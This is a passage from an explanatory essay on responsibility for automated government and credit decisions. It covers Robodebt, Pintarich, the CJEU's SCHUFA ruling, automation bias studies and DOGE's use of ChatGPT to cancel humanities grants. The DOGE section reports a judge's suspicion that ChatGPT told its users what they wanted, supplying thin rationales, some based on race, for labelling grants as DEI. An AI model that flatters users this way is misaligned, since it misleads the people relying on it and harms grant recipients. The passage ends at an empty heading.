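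Withnell's deception does not fully explain the approval. The two officials he misled, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride, had first thought that the law would have to change, but by late March had decided that it wouldn't. Ryman and his manager, Scott Britton, honestly believed that automatic averaging was the same in principle as the old last resort. Lawyers at Human Services could have corrected them, but in January Ryman had asked only about online notices and whether the department could apply a result automatically when someone failed to respond. The lawyers answered those questions, but he hadn't asked whether averaging was lawful. The approval is an example of the problem of many hands, since several people each held part of the information and few of them lied.

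### How the scheme survived until 2019

Human Services ran a pilot in 2015, then sent out demands on a much larger scale. Alan Tudge, the department's minister, warned on television that people who owed money "may end up in prison", according to the public administration scholar Moynihan in *Robodebt*. By the end of 2016, recipients, journalists and lawyers were attacking the scheme's accuracy and legality. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements.

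The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies, had opened an inquiry and asked Social Services for its legal advice. Wilson left the December 2014 advice out of the first reply. When the department later supplied it, she told the Ombudsman that it concerned a different proposal and that later revisions had removed the need for a new law. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with legislation, and Human Services resumed it. The Ombudsman had all the formal features of a forum in Bovens's sense, but it depended on the people under investigation for the most important document.

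In 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where recipients could challenge their debts, began to rule that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, though an appeal might have led to a binding court judgment, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level welfare decisions. Each ruling therefore helped only the person who had brought the case, and the department kept using the method on everyone else.

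The scheme stopped only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior barrister, advised in September 2019 that aspects of income averaging were unlawful. In November the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student whose tax refund it had taken to repay a supposed debt. The court declared, with both sides' consent, that the information available could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the money. That month the government also announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone.

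When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Under the settlement, the government refunded what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, an average of less than A$300 per person before legal costs. Evidence from the Royal Commission later led the claimants to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* puts total repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion, which seems to include the cancelled debts. According to the Royal Commission, the scheme contributed to at least three known suicides.

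### Who answered for it

A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. She reported in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted her verdict that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes also referred people for further investigation in a chapter she asked the government to keep sealed to avoid prejudicing any trial.

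Six of the referrals went to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 not to investigate. After complaints, the inspector who oversees the commission found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A deputy commissioner then investigated and published the results in March 2026.

| Person and post at the time | What the Royal Commission alleged | Result in 2026 |
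|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Helped word a proposal that misled cabinet | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services officials |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, group manager, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
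| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Took part in misleading cabinet and tried to keep the illegality from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | May have known the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly failed to ask | No corrupt conduct |

Withnell and Wilson had both retired, and neither will face trial over these findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission can compel people to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot then use the answers against them. Withnell, for instance, admitted when compelled to answer that he had always known about the averaging, but the commission thought that without this admission a jury would still have reasonable doubt.

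Holmes and the anti-corruption investigators disagreed most about Morrison. In February he had approved a brief that described a change in the law as necessary, but in March he took a proposal to cabinet that described it as unnecessary. Holmes thought the difference raised the question of whether he had dishonestly avoided asking about it. The investigators answered that his portfolio had 51 proposals in that budget, that ministers worked mainly from short summaries by the Department of Finance, and that they had to trust the officials who signed off the details. They added that if Morrison had asked, his department would probably have assured him that it now understood the scheme better and that the scheme was lawful.

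That is a reasonable defence against an accusation of dishonesty. It also describes a minister who had formal authority over the scheme but very little real authority, much like the manager who signs for the top-ranked bid. A finding about corruption doesn't settle whether he should have accepted that position. If he had asked about the legal problem, even without effect, somebody would have had to explain in writing why it had gone away. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the result as clearing him of misleading cabinet. The investigators agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms and wrote that serious maladministration is often not corruption.

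In September 2024, after the public service's own disciplinary process, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that Campbell and her successor as secretary, Renée Leon, had breached the code of conduct. Both had left the service, so it could not fine or demote them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended a power to make formal disciplinary declarations against former officials, who could otherwise avoid a finding by resigning.

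In the same period, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and often demanded back everything they had received, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Unlike Robodebt, this case involved machine learning. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to choose claims for checking, and the model counted the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. The ruinous size of the demands, however, came from officials' strict reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The resignation was a lighter consequence than it sounds, because an election was already due in March, and Rutte's party won it and he stayed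 on as prime minister.

### When a computer's output counts as a decision

Holmes could work out who had chosen Robodebt, but a person who receives a computer-generated demand first needs to know whether any official has legally made a decision that can be challenged. Several Australian statutes treat the computer's output as an official's decision. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the department's secretary to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each one as the secretary's own. The Migration Act 1958 has a similar clause for the immigration minister, who may also replace some computer decisions with ones more favourable to the applicant.

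These clauses ensure that someone is responsible for the decision and that the recipient can appeal, but they do not make the decision correct. An official who assumed a steady income without evidence would have acted unlawfully, and treating a computer's assumption as that official's own does not make it lawful. The clauses also do not identify who was at fault, because the secretary is responsible for every automated result, including those from a program that a predecessor approved.

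*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without such a clause. Pintarich owed tax and interest. In December 2014 the Tax Office wrote that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including the interest. He paid on time, but the office later told him he still owed interest. An officer had produced the letter by entering details into a computer template and had not checked the text before it went out.

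The Federal Court's appeal bench ruled against Pintarich by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and an outward expression of that conclusion. Pintarich had a letter, but no officer had concluded that the tax office should cancel the interest. The letter was therefore not a decision, and the office could still pursue the interest. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision has to adapt to technology, since machines now do part or all of the deciding, and that an agency should not be able to disown what it has presented to the public as its decision.

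The majority had a practical concern, since a typing error could otherwise write off a large tax debt. But under their test, the less an agency's staff have thought about its output, the more easily the agency can disown it. Air Canada had less room to disown its output in Moffatt's case, because a test of reasonable care does not require anyone to have reached a conclusion.

### The law that Australia has not yet passed

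Clauses like section 6A apply only to the statutes that contain them. The European Union restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but Australia has no general law on how its federal agencies may automate decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider introducing one. Under such a law, people affected would have a clear way to seek a review, departments would explain in plain language where they used automation, and outside experts could examine the rules and algorithms. A separate body would monitor and audit the systems.

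The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, and the Attorney-General's Department finished consulting the public in January 2025. By 5 November 2026 it had given no date for a draft law, according to the Vietnamese news agency report *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (Tin Tức TTXVN, 2026).

Before any new law on automated decisions was in place, the government introduced a tool that sets how much home-care funding an older person receives. Human assessors could not change its results, even when they saw a mistake. The report from Vietnam describes research by the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent Australian institute, which found that the tool regularly underestimated people's needs. *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), by Kate Chaney MP, who is campaigning for stricter rules, says that after complaints and pressure from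 the Senate, the government allowed corrections only where a result was "clearly incorrect".

Automation may go further in disability support. A government bill would allow computers to take decisions that involve exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, according to Feedbagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making*. The majority found that Pintarich's letter lacked the last of these, which a computer could supply under the bill. In June, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) objected that the bill would also remove many of the protections that apply when a person decides.

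Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, let a human override high-risk ones and offer a fast review. KY Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* reported that the government was unlikely to support the bill while working on its own version. In early November the bill was still before the House of Representatives.

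## The SCHUFA ruling on when a credit score counts as a decision

One government ran every part of Robodebt, so a public inquiry could trace the choice through its files. Establishing who decided is harder when one company calculates a result and another acts on it. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on such a case, *OQ v Land Hessen*. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the company involved.

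SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely a person is to repay a loan. To calculate a score, SCHUFA places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights on grounds of business confidentiality. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the actual decisions.

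The lender could have referred the question back to SCHUFA, because lenders generally receive the score without knowing how SCHUFA calculated it. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA had already made an automated decision by producing the score.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

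The ruling depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU treats the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected.

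The prohibition has three exceptions.

| When the law allows an automated decision | How a lender or agency might use the exception | What protects the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| It is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person | A lender argues that it could not offer instant online loans otherwise | A right to have a human intervene, to put one's own case and to contest the decision |
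| EU or national law authorises it | A statute permits agencies to produce a certain kind of score | Safeguards in that law, which must include the same rights and measures against error and discrimination |
| The person has given explicit consent | The applicant agrees to an automated answer | The same rights as under a contract |

Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, face further limits. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* explains that the contract exception is narrow because a company has to justify why the contract needs an automated decision. The exception also fit SCHUFA's case poorly, since OQ had wanted a contract with the lender rather than SCHUFA.

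### Why the court treated the score as a decision

The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument that the bank decides and the agency merely informs it. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The remaining question was how a score affected the applicant, and the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the agency that produced it has made an automated decision under Article 22.

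The main reason for this reading was practical. People subject to an automated decision may demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from whoever made it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ might be entitled to an explanation from the bank, which did not have the information to give one. SCHUFA knew the logic but would not have to explain it, because it would not have made the decision.

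In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan and SCHUFA had much of the real authority. The CJEU attached legal duties to the real authority. This is almost the reverse of the Australian majority's approach in Pintarich, where the tax office was not bound by a letter because no officer had thought about it. Under Article 22, the absence of human thought triggers the protection. The ruling does not release the bank, whose refusal may also be an automated decision.

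The test leaves much unsettled, including how heavily a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below its cut-off score plainly does. If a second bank also weighs income and savings and refuses 60 of every 100, a court could go either way, because the CJEU gave no threshold. SCHUFA might send both banks the same score for the same person and count as the decider in one case but not the other. It cannot tell which from its own files, because the answer depends on how its clients use the score. An agency therefore has a reason to ask clients to promise in writing that they consider other factors, whether or not they do.

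The ruling still allowed credit scoring, but SCHUFA now needed one of the exceptions. The most likely one was in a section of Germany's data protection act on the use of scores. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about that section, partly because it regulated how companies use a score but not how an agency produces one. The CJEU returned the case to Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided a valid exception, as the law firm Michalsons notes.

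### What the agency has to explain

SCHUFA established who owed the explanation but not what it should contain. That question came up in Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer had a good score despite the refusal. She asked for the logic behind the refusal, and her dispute with the agency reached the CJEU as *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

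In February 2025 the court ruled that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the court as requiring the agency to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. A general brochure about scoring would not be enough, and neither would a complicated formula or a description of every step in the calculation, since few customers could use either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

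An agency following that suggestion might write that the applicant scored 580, the operator required 600, and she would have scored 612 without one unpaid bill from 2022. If she in fact paid that bill on time, she knows which entry to dispute. But often any one of several changes would have been enough for her to pass, and the agency chooses which to mention. It could truthfully cite the unpaid bill and leave out that a different postcode would also have been enough, in which case she would have no reason to ask whether her address should count.

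Agencies can still claim trade secrecy, but they can't decide for themselves whether the claim is valid. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that they must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. This gives a forum, in Bovens's sense, information it can question the agency about. OQ had only SCHUFA's assertion that the weights had to stay secret.

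### Other rules on who may hand a decision over

Article 22 covers both companies and public bodies, and whether it applies depends mainly on how a decision affects a person. Whether other laws apply depends first on who makes the decision or what kind of decision it is.

| Law | What the decider needs before using the system | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | A legal provision that allows full automation | No automation where the authority has discretion or a margin of judgement |
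| EU AI Act, for systems it classes as high-risk | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Requires oversight but no specific legal permission to automate |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | For most decisions, an ordinary legal basis for using the data | Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data |

The German section, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue formal decisions entirely by machine only if a legal provision allows the automation and the law leaves only one correct answer once the facts are known. A computer may therefore calculate a fixed fee, but not decide whether a hardship is serious enough to waive it. Australia's disability bill, by contrast, would let computers exercise discretion.

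Section 35a's ban on automating discretionary decisions would not have stopped Robodebt, because Robodebt's averaging rule involved no discretion. The requirement for legal permission might have stopped it, because officials would have had to put the automation into a legal text instead of asking their lawyers a narrower question. But German welfare decisions come under section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Section 35a also does not apply when an official makes the final decision, even if that official approves whatever the computer recommends.

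The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates that last situation more directly. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect financial fraud. Developers must design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that assigned oversight to a trainee with no power to approve a loan would breach this duty.

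Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU but loosened it in 2025. A lender no longer has to show that an automated refusal is necessary for a contract, that a law authorises it or that the applicant consented, unless the decision uses sensitive data. It must still tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The protection now comes mostly after the decision, and the applicant has to ask for it. The 2025 act counts a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

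### What the EU had changed by December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify much of the EU's digital law. The part on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply, and postponed many of them. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the delay covers stand-alone systems used in credit assessment, employment and education. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027. Until then, a European bank does not have to assign its credit-scoring system an overseer with the authority the act describes.

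The part on the GDPR, which was still a proposal, would make the contract exception easier to use. At present, if a human could make the decision just as effectively, that counts against a company's claim that automation is necessary. Under the Commission's proposal, that possibility alone would no longer defeat the claim. A lender could then argue that its contracts require automatic refusals even though its experienced loan officers could handle the applications.

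The Commission had also wanted to reword Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, but member states resisted. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, an April 2026 explanatory note by officials of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, describes a compromise that kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions but accepted the Commission's point about contracts. The wider exception for contracts would apply under either wording, so the difference matters less to a rejected borrower than it might seem.

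The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks on the final text cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Parliament had not done so by 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Article 22 therefore still applied in its original form in early December.

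### Whether a human in the loop helps

Under all these laws, human involvement can either make a decision lawful or take it outside the rules on automation, so a company can be tempted to hire a few people to click "approve". Four Uber drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber's systems flagged them for suspected fraud and the company deactivated their accounts. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article from November 2026, reports that Uber had not heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

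The article describes a study by Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute, which applied the proposed changes to this case. They conclude that the changes would have strengthened Uber's position, because the company could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary to perform its contracts with drivers. The Commission's package would also give companies more grounds to refuse a worker's request for data, for example if the worker wanted it as evidence in an employment dispute. Drivers might then struggle to find out whether anyone had reviewed their cases.

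Genuine reviewers make mistakes too. Psychologists call the tendency to give a machine's advice too much weight "automation bias." In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed decades of research, much of it on pilots and other operators. They found this bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice or instructions alone did not remove it. Like the manager with the forty bids, these operators had limited attention for checking.

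Expertise helps people somewhat in resisting a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 45%. All of them could see the scan and could have ignored the suggestion.

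Two studies from 2025 looked at discrimination, which human review is often supposed to catch:

- The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested about 1,400 professionals from human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system's advice as a fair one's.
- Wilson and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Without a biased recommendation they chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the system strongly favoured one group, they followed it up to 90% of the time.

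Both were simulations, and a loan officer who has to meet the applicant may take more care. But office conditions can also make review worse. From 2014 until 2019, Polish job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Niklas (2019), writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch, gave reasons that included a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Better training might have changed that belief, but probably not the lack of time or the fear of repercussions.

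In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues more broadly against relying on reviewers. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that they ask people to do things the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, such as spotting a system's errors. He thinks the policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a doubtful system by pointing to the person who checks it. That person can then become Elish's moral crumple zone, taking the blame when the system fails.

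Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review both. This process addresses the choice to delegate, which a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot undo. It would also be slow, and an agency with thousands of minor automated decisions might reasonably object to running an experiment for each. Review by elected representatives can also become a formality as easily as a reviewer's signature can.

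Others reply that the evidence usually cited comes from poorly designed human review, and that people catch errors under better conditions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The staff see a computer-generated risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family and the call, and overriding the recommendation was an accepted part of their job.

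Neither result holds everywhere. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore most useful when they have information that the system lacks. The Allegheny staff had such information, but a bank employee who receives only SCHUFA's score has no way to check it. The explanation that the CJEU requires goes to the applicant, so the employee may learn what was wrong with the score only if the applicant complains.

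Time is the condition that laws specify least. Suppose a bank's system refuses 200 applications a day and a proper check takes 12 minutes. Checking them all would take 40 hours of work a day, or five full-time reviewers. If the bank hires only one, that person has less than two and a half minutes for each file and will probably agree with the system most of the time, whatever their formal role. The manager who set the staffing level has therefore decided how many refusals can be properly checked, even though the reviewer may have authority to reverse any of them.

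An inspector could ask a bank how many cases its reviewers handle and what share of the results they change. A low share might mean that the reviewers are careless or that the system is good. Airports face the same uncertainty with security staff, so they insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray pictures and record how many the staff notice. A lender could test its reviewers the same way by adding files with known errors to their daily work, provided that it corrected the errors before any applicant received an answer.

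## How US government staff used ChatGPT to choose which humanities grants to cancel

Two men used ChatGPT to help compile a list of grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In April 2025 an official with legal authority over the grants noticed mistakes in the list and objected, but the two men overruled him. More than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, were cancelled.

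The two men worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created in January 2025 and Elon Musk led. Scholars' associations, the Authors Guild and several recipients sued. On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled that the cancellations were unlawful. In her 143-page ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), she reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and depositions (sworn pretrial testimony).

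### From keyword searches to a list

Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, who must normally wait for advice from a council that includes 26 private citizens. Outside experts and staff review each application before the council sees it. The agency rarely cancels grants. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations, and the examples he gave involved recipients who had broken their grant terms.

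On his first day in office, Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. DEI is a broad label for efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination. NEH staff responded by rating the grants awarded since Joe Biden became president in January 2021. They marked each one high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection with DEI and related subjects.

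DOGE then sent Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, both in their twenties. They came from tech backgrounds and had joined through Musk's allies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. Neither had ever worked in government, administered grants or judged the merit of humanities projects. Before they first met the NEH's leaders on 12 March 2025, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for what he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "melting pot" and "gay". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years. About $322 million of the grant money was still unspent, and Cavanaugh suggested that the government could "presumably" recover it.

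Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "not applicable". He gave it each project's short description from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for answers of fewer than 120 characters that started with yes or no, followed by an explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications or look at the projects' websites.

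The question favoured a yes, because the words "at all" made the faintest connection sufficient. The choice of grants also made mistakes run in one direction. Staff had already found no connection with DEI in these projects, so ChatGPT could add grants to the DEI list but could not take any off. The length limit left room for an assertion but hardly for an argument. These are some of the grants that ChatGPT flagged:

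| Project | ChatGPT's reason for connecting it with DEI |
|---|---|
| A whaling museum's pavilion for a whale skeleton | It would create an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrated Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops orchestra broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | It shared "valuable cultural heritage" |
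| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It contributed to understanding Roman history and law |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry had influenced city officials |

The last answer was nearly 180 characters long, so ChatGPT did not reliably follow even the length limit. McMahon suspects that it inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please the user. She cites no test of this, and the wording of the question might explain the answers just as well.

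Fox copied the answers word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings. By McMahon's count, DOGE identified 1,057 grants as related to DEI and cancelled them for that reason alone. But its lists contained about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. DOGE therefore cancelled roughly 420 grants without labelling them as DEI, and a project had little protection if ChatGPT said it was unrelated to DEI. ChatGPT may have mattered less for choosing the grants than for supplying a written reason for each one.

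### The anthology of Soviet Jewish writers

One flagged project was an anthology, *In the Shadow of the Holocaust: Short Fiction by Jewish Writers from the Soviet Union*. According to its description in the spreadsheet, the stories dealt with how to give testimony, remember victims and "live on in the face of overwhelming destruction". NEH staff had presumably marked it "not applicable", since those were the grants on which Fox used ChatGPT.

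ChatGPT answered that the anthology explored Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust in the USSR and highlighted "witnessing, memory, and resilience". That was a fair summary of the book, but it did not explain why those themes counted as DEI. Fox added this answer to the spreadsheet as the rationale. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh meaningfully checked whether any of ChatGPT's rationales made sense. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE excluded anything related to DEI from the list of grants to keep, so the anthology could not go on that list once it was labeled DEI.

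Recipients got a form letter in the first days of April. The version that McMahon reproduces said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE had not checked whether individual recipients had complied. The letter did not mention DEI, ChatGPT or the content of anyone's project. One recipient, Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, had taken leave from teaching because her grant required it, and lost the rest of the grant partway through the year.

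### What the acting chairman decided

On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that "we're getting pressure from the top on this". He added that DOGE would prefer McDonald to stay on its side, but that McDonald should let them know if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that they had received no such pressure from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

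McDonald replied the next day. He argued that DOGE had no justification for cancelling projects whose own "DEI Rationale" made clear that they had no DEI component, and that it should let them continue. But he also wrote, "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation.

Nobody had told McDonald that the rationales came from ChatGPT, and he later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for this work. DOGE staff drafted the letters, typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom with his permission, and sent them from an email address outside the NEH. The NEH's chief information officer told one recipient that DOGE had cancelled the award and that staff like himself "didn't realize it was happening".

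In his deposition, McDonald nevertheless claimed to have been "the final decider". McMahon did not believe him and called his name on the letters a "fig leaf". One reason was that he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones. DOGE had also cancelled a Holocaust education programme at Seton Hall University, which McDonald considered neither DEI nor wasteful.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, McDonald had formal authority and DOGE had real authority. He had less control than the manager who signs for the top-ranked bid, because she could choose another bid if she took the time to look. McDonald did look at the list, and his objections changed nothing. He could still have refused to let DOGE use his name. Fox's message implied that the cancellations would go ahead without him, but DOGE would then have had to send them under its own name or find someone else to sign.

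### How ChatGPT's role came out

Government lawyers first produced 27 documents as the official record of the decision, none of which showed who had chosen the grants or mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. Like the Ombudsman in the Robodebt affair, McMahon had at first depended on the people under scrutiny for the most important evidence, but she could compel them to produce it.

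In a 2025 ruling, McMahon had temporarily blocked the cancellations on free speech grounds but found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE lacked authority. With the new evidence from emails and depositions, they won on that claim too.

### Three separate legal grounds

McMahon's three grounds are independent, and ChatGPT matters to them in different ways.

The first is that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants. Congress had put the NEH's chairperson in charge of them and had given DOGE no role. Trump's executive orders told DOGE staff to advise the heads of agencies, and the government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". McMahon held that a president cannot use an executive order to supply a power that Congress withheld. On this reasoning, DOGE's choices would have had no legal effect even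 if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application and not used ChatGPT.

The second ground is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A government may choose its own message, but McMahon found that NEH grants pay for other people's speech. Recipients can hold the copyright in their work, and their publications state that the views are not necessarily the agency's. The government therefore could not withdraw grants over viewpoints it disliked. McMahon found that it had done so with the DEI grants and had also penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration. Officials who cancel a grant because they wrongly believe it expresses a disfavoured view are still punishing that view, so it did not matter whether ChatGPT had labelled a project correctly.

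The third is equal protection, which the courts read into the Fifth Amendment. It requires a strong justification when the federal government classifies by race, religion or sex. Fox's search terms explicitly named such categories, and ChatGPT often based its answers on them. It labelled a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas. When asked about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, whose victims were Black Americans, Fox agreed with the DEI label because the film was "focused on a singular race". He also testified that he had done nothing to prevent ChatGPT from discriminating by race.

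This ground may be the most contestable, because the labels mainly described the subjects of projects rather than the race or sex of the grant recipients. McMahon treated classifying projects by subject as enough. She also considered the government's reasons for the cuts, such as rewarding merit and reducing waste, and found that a project's connection with a particular race or religion was not evidence of merit or waste.

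### The argument that ChatGPT had done it

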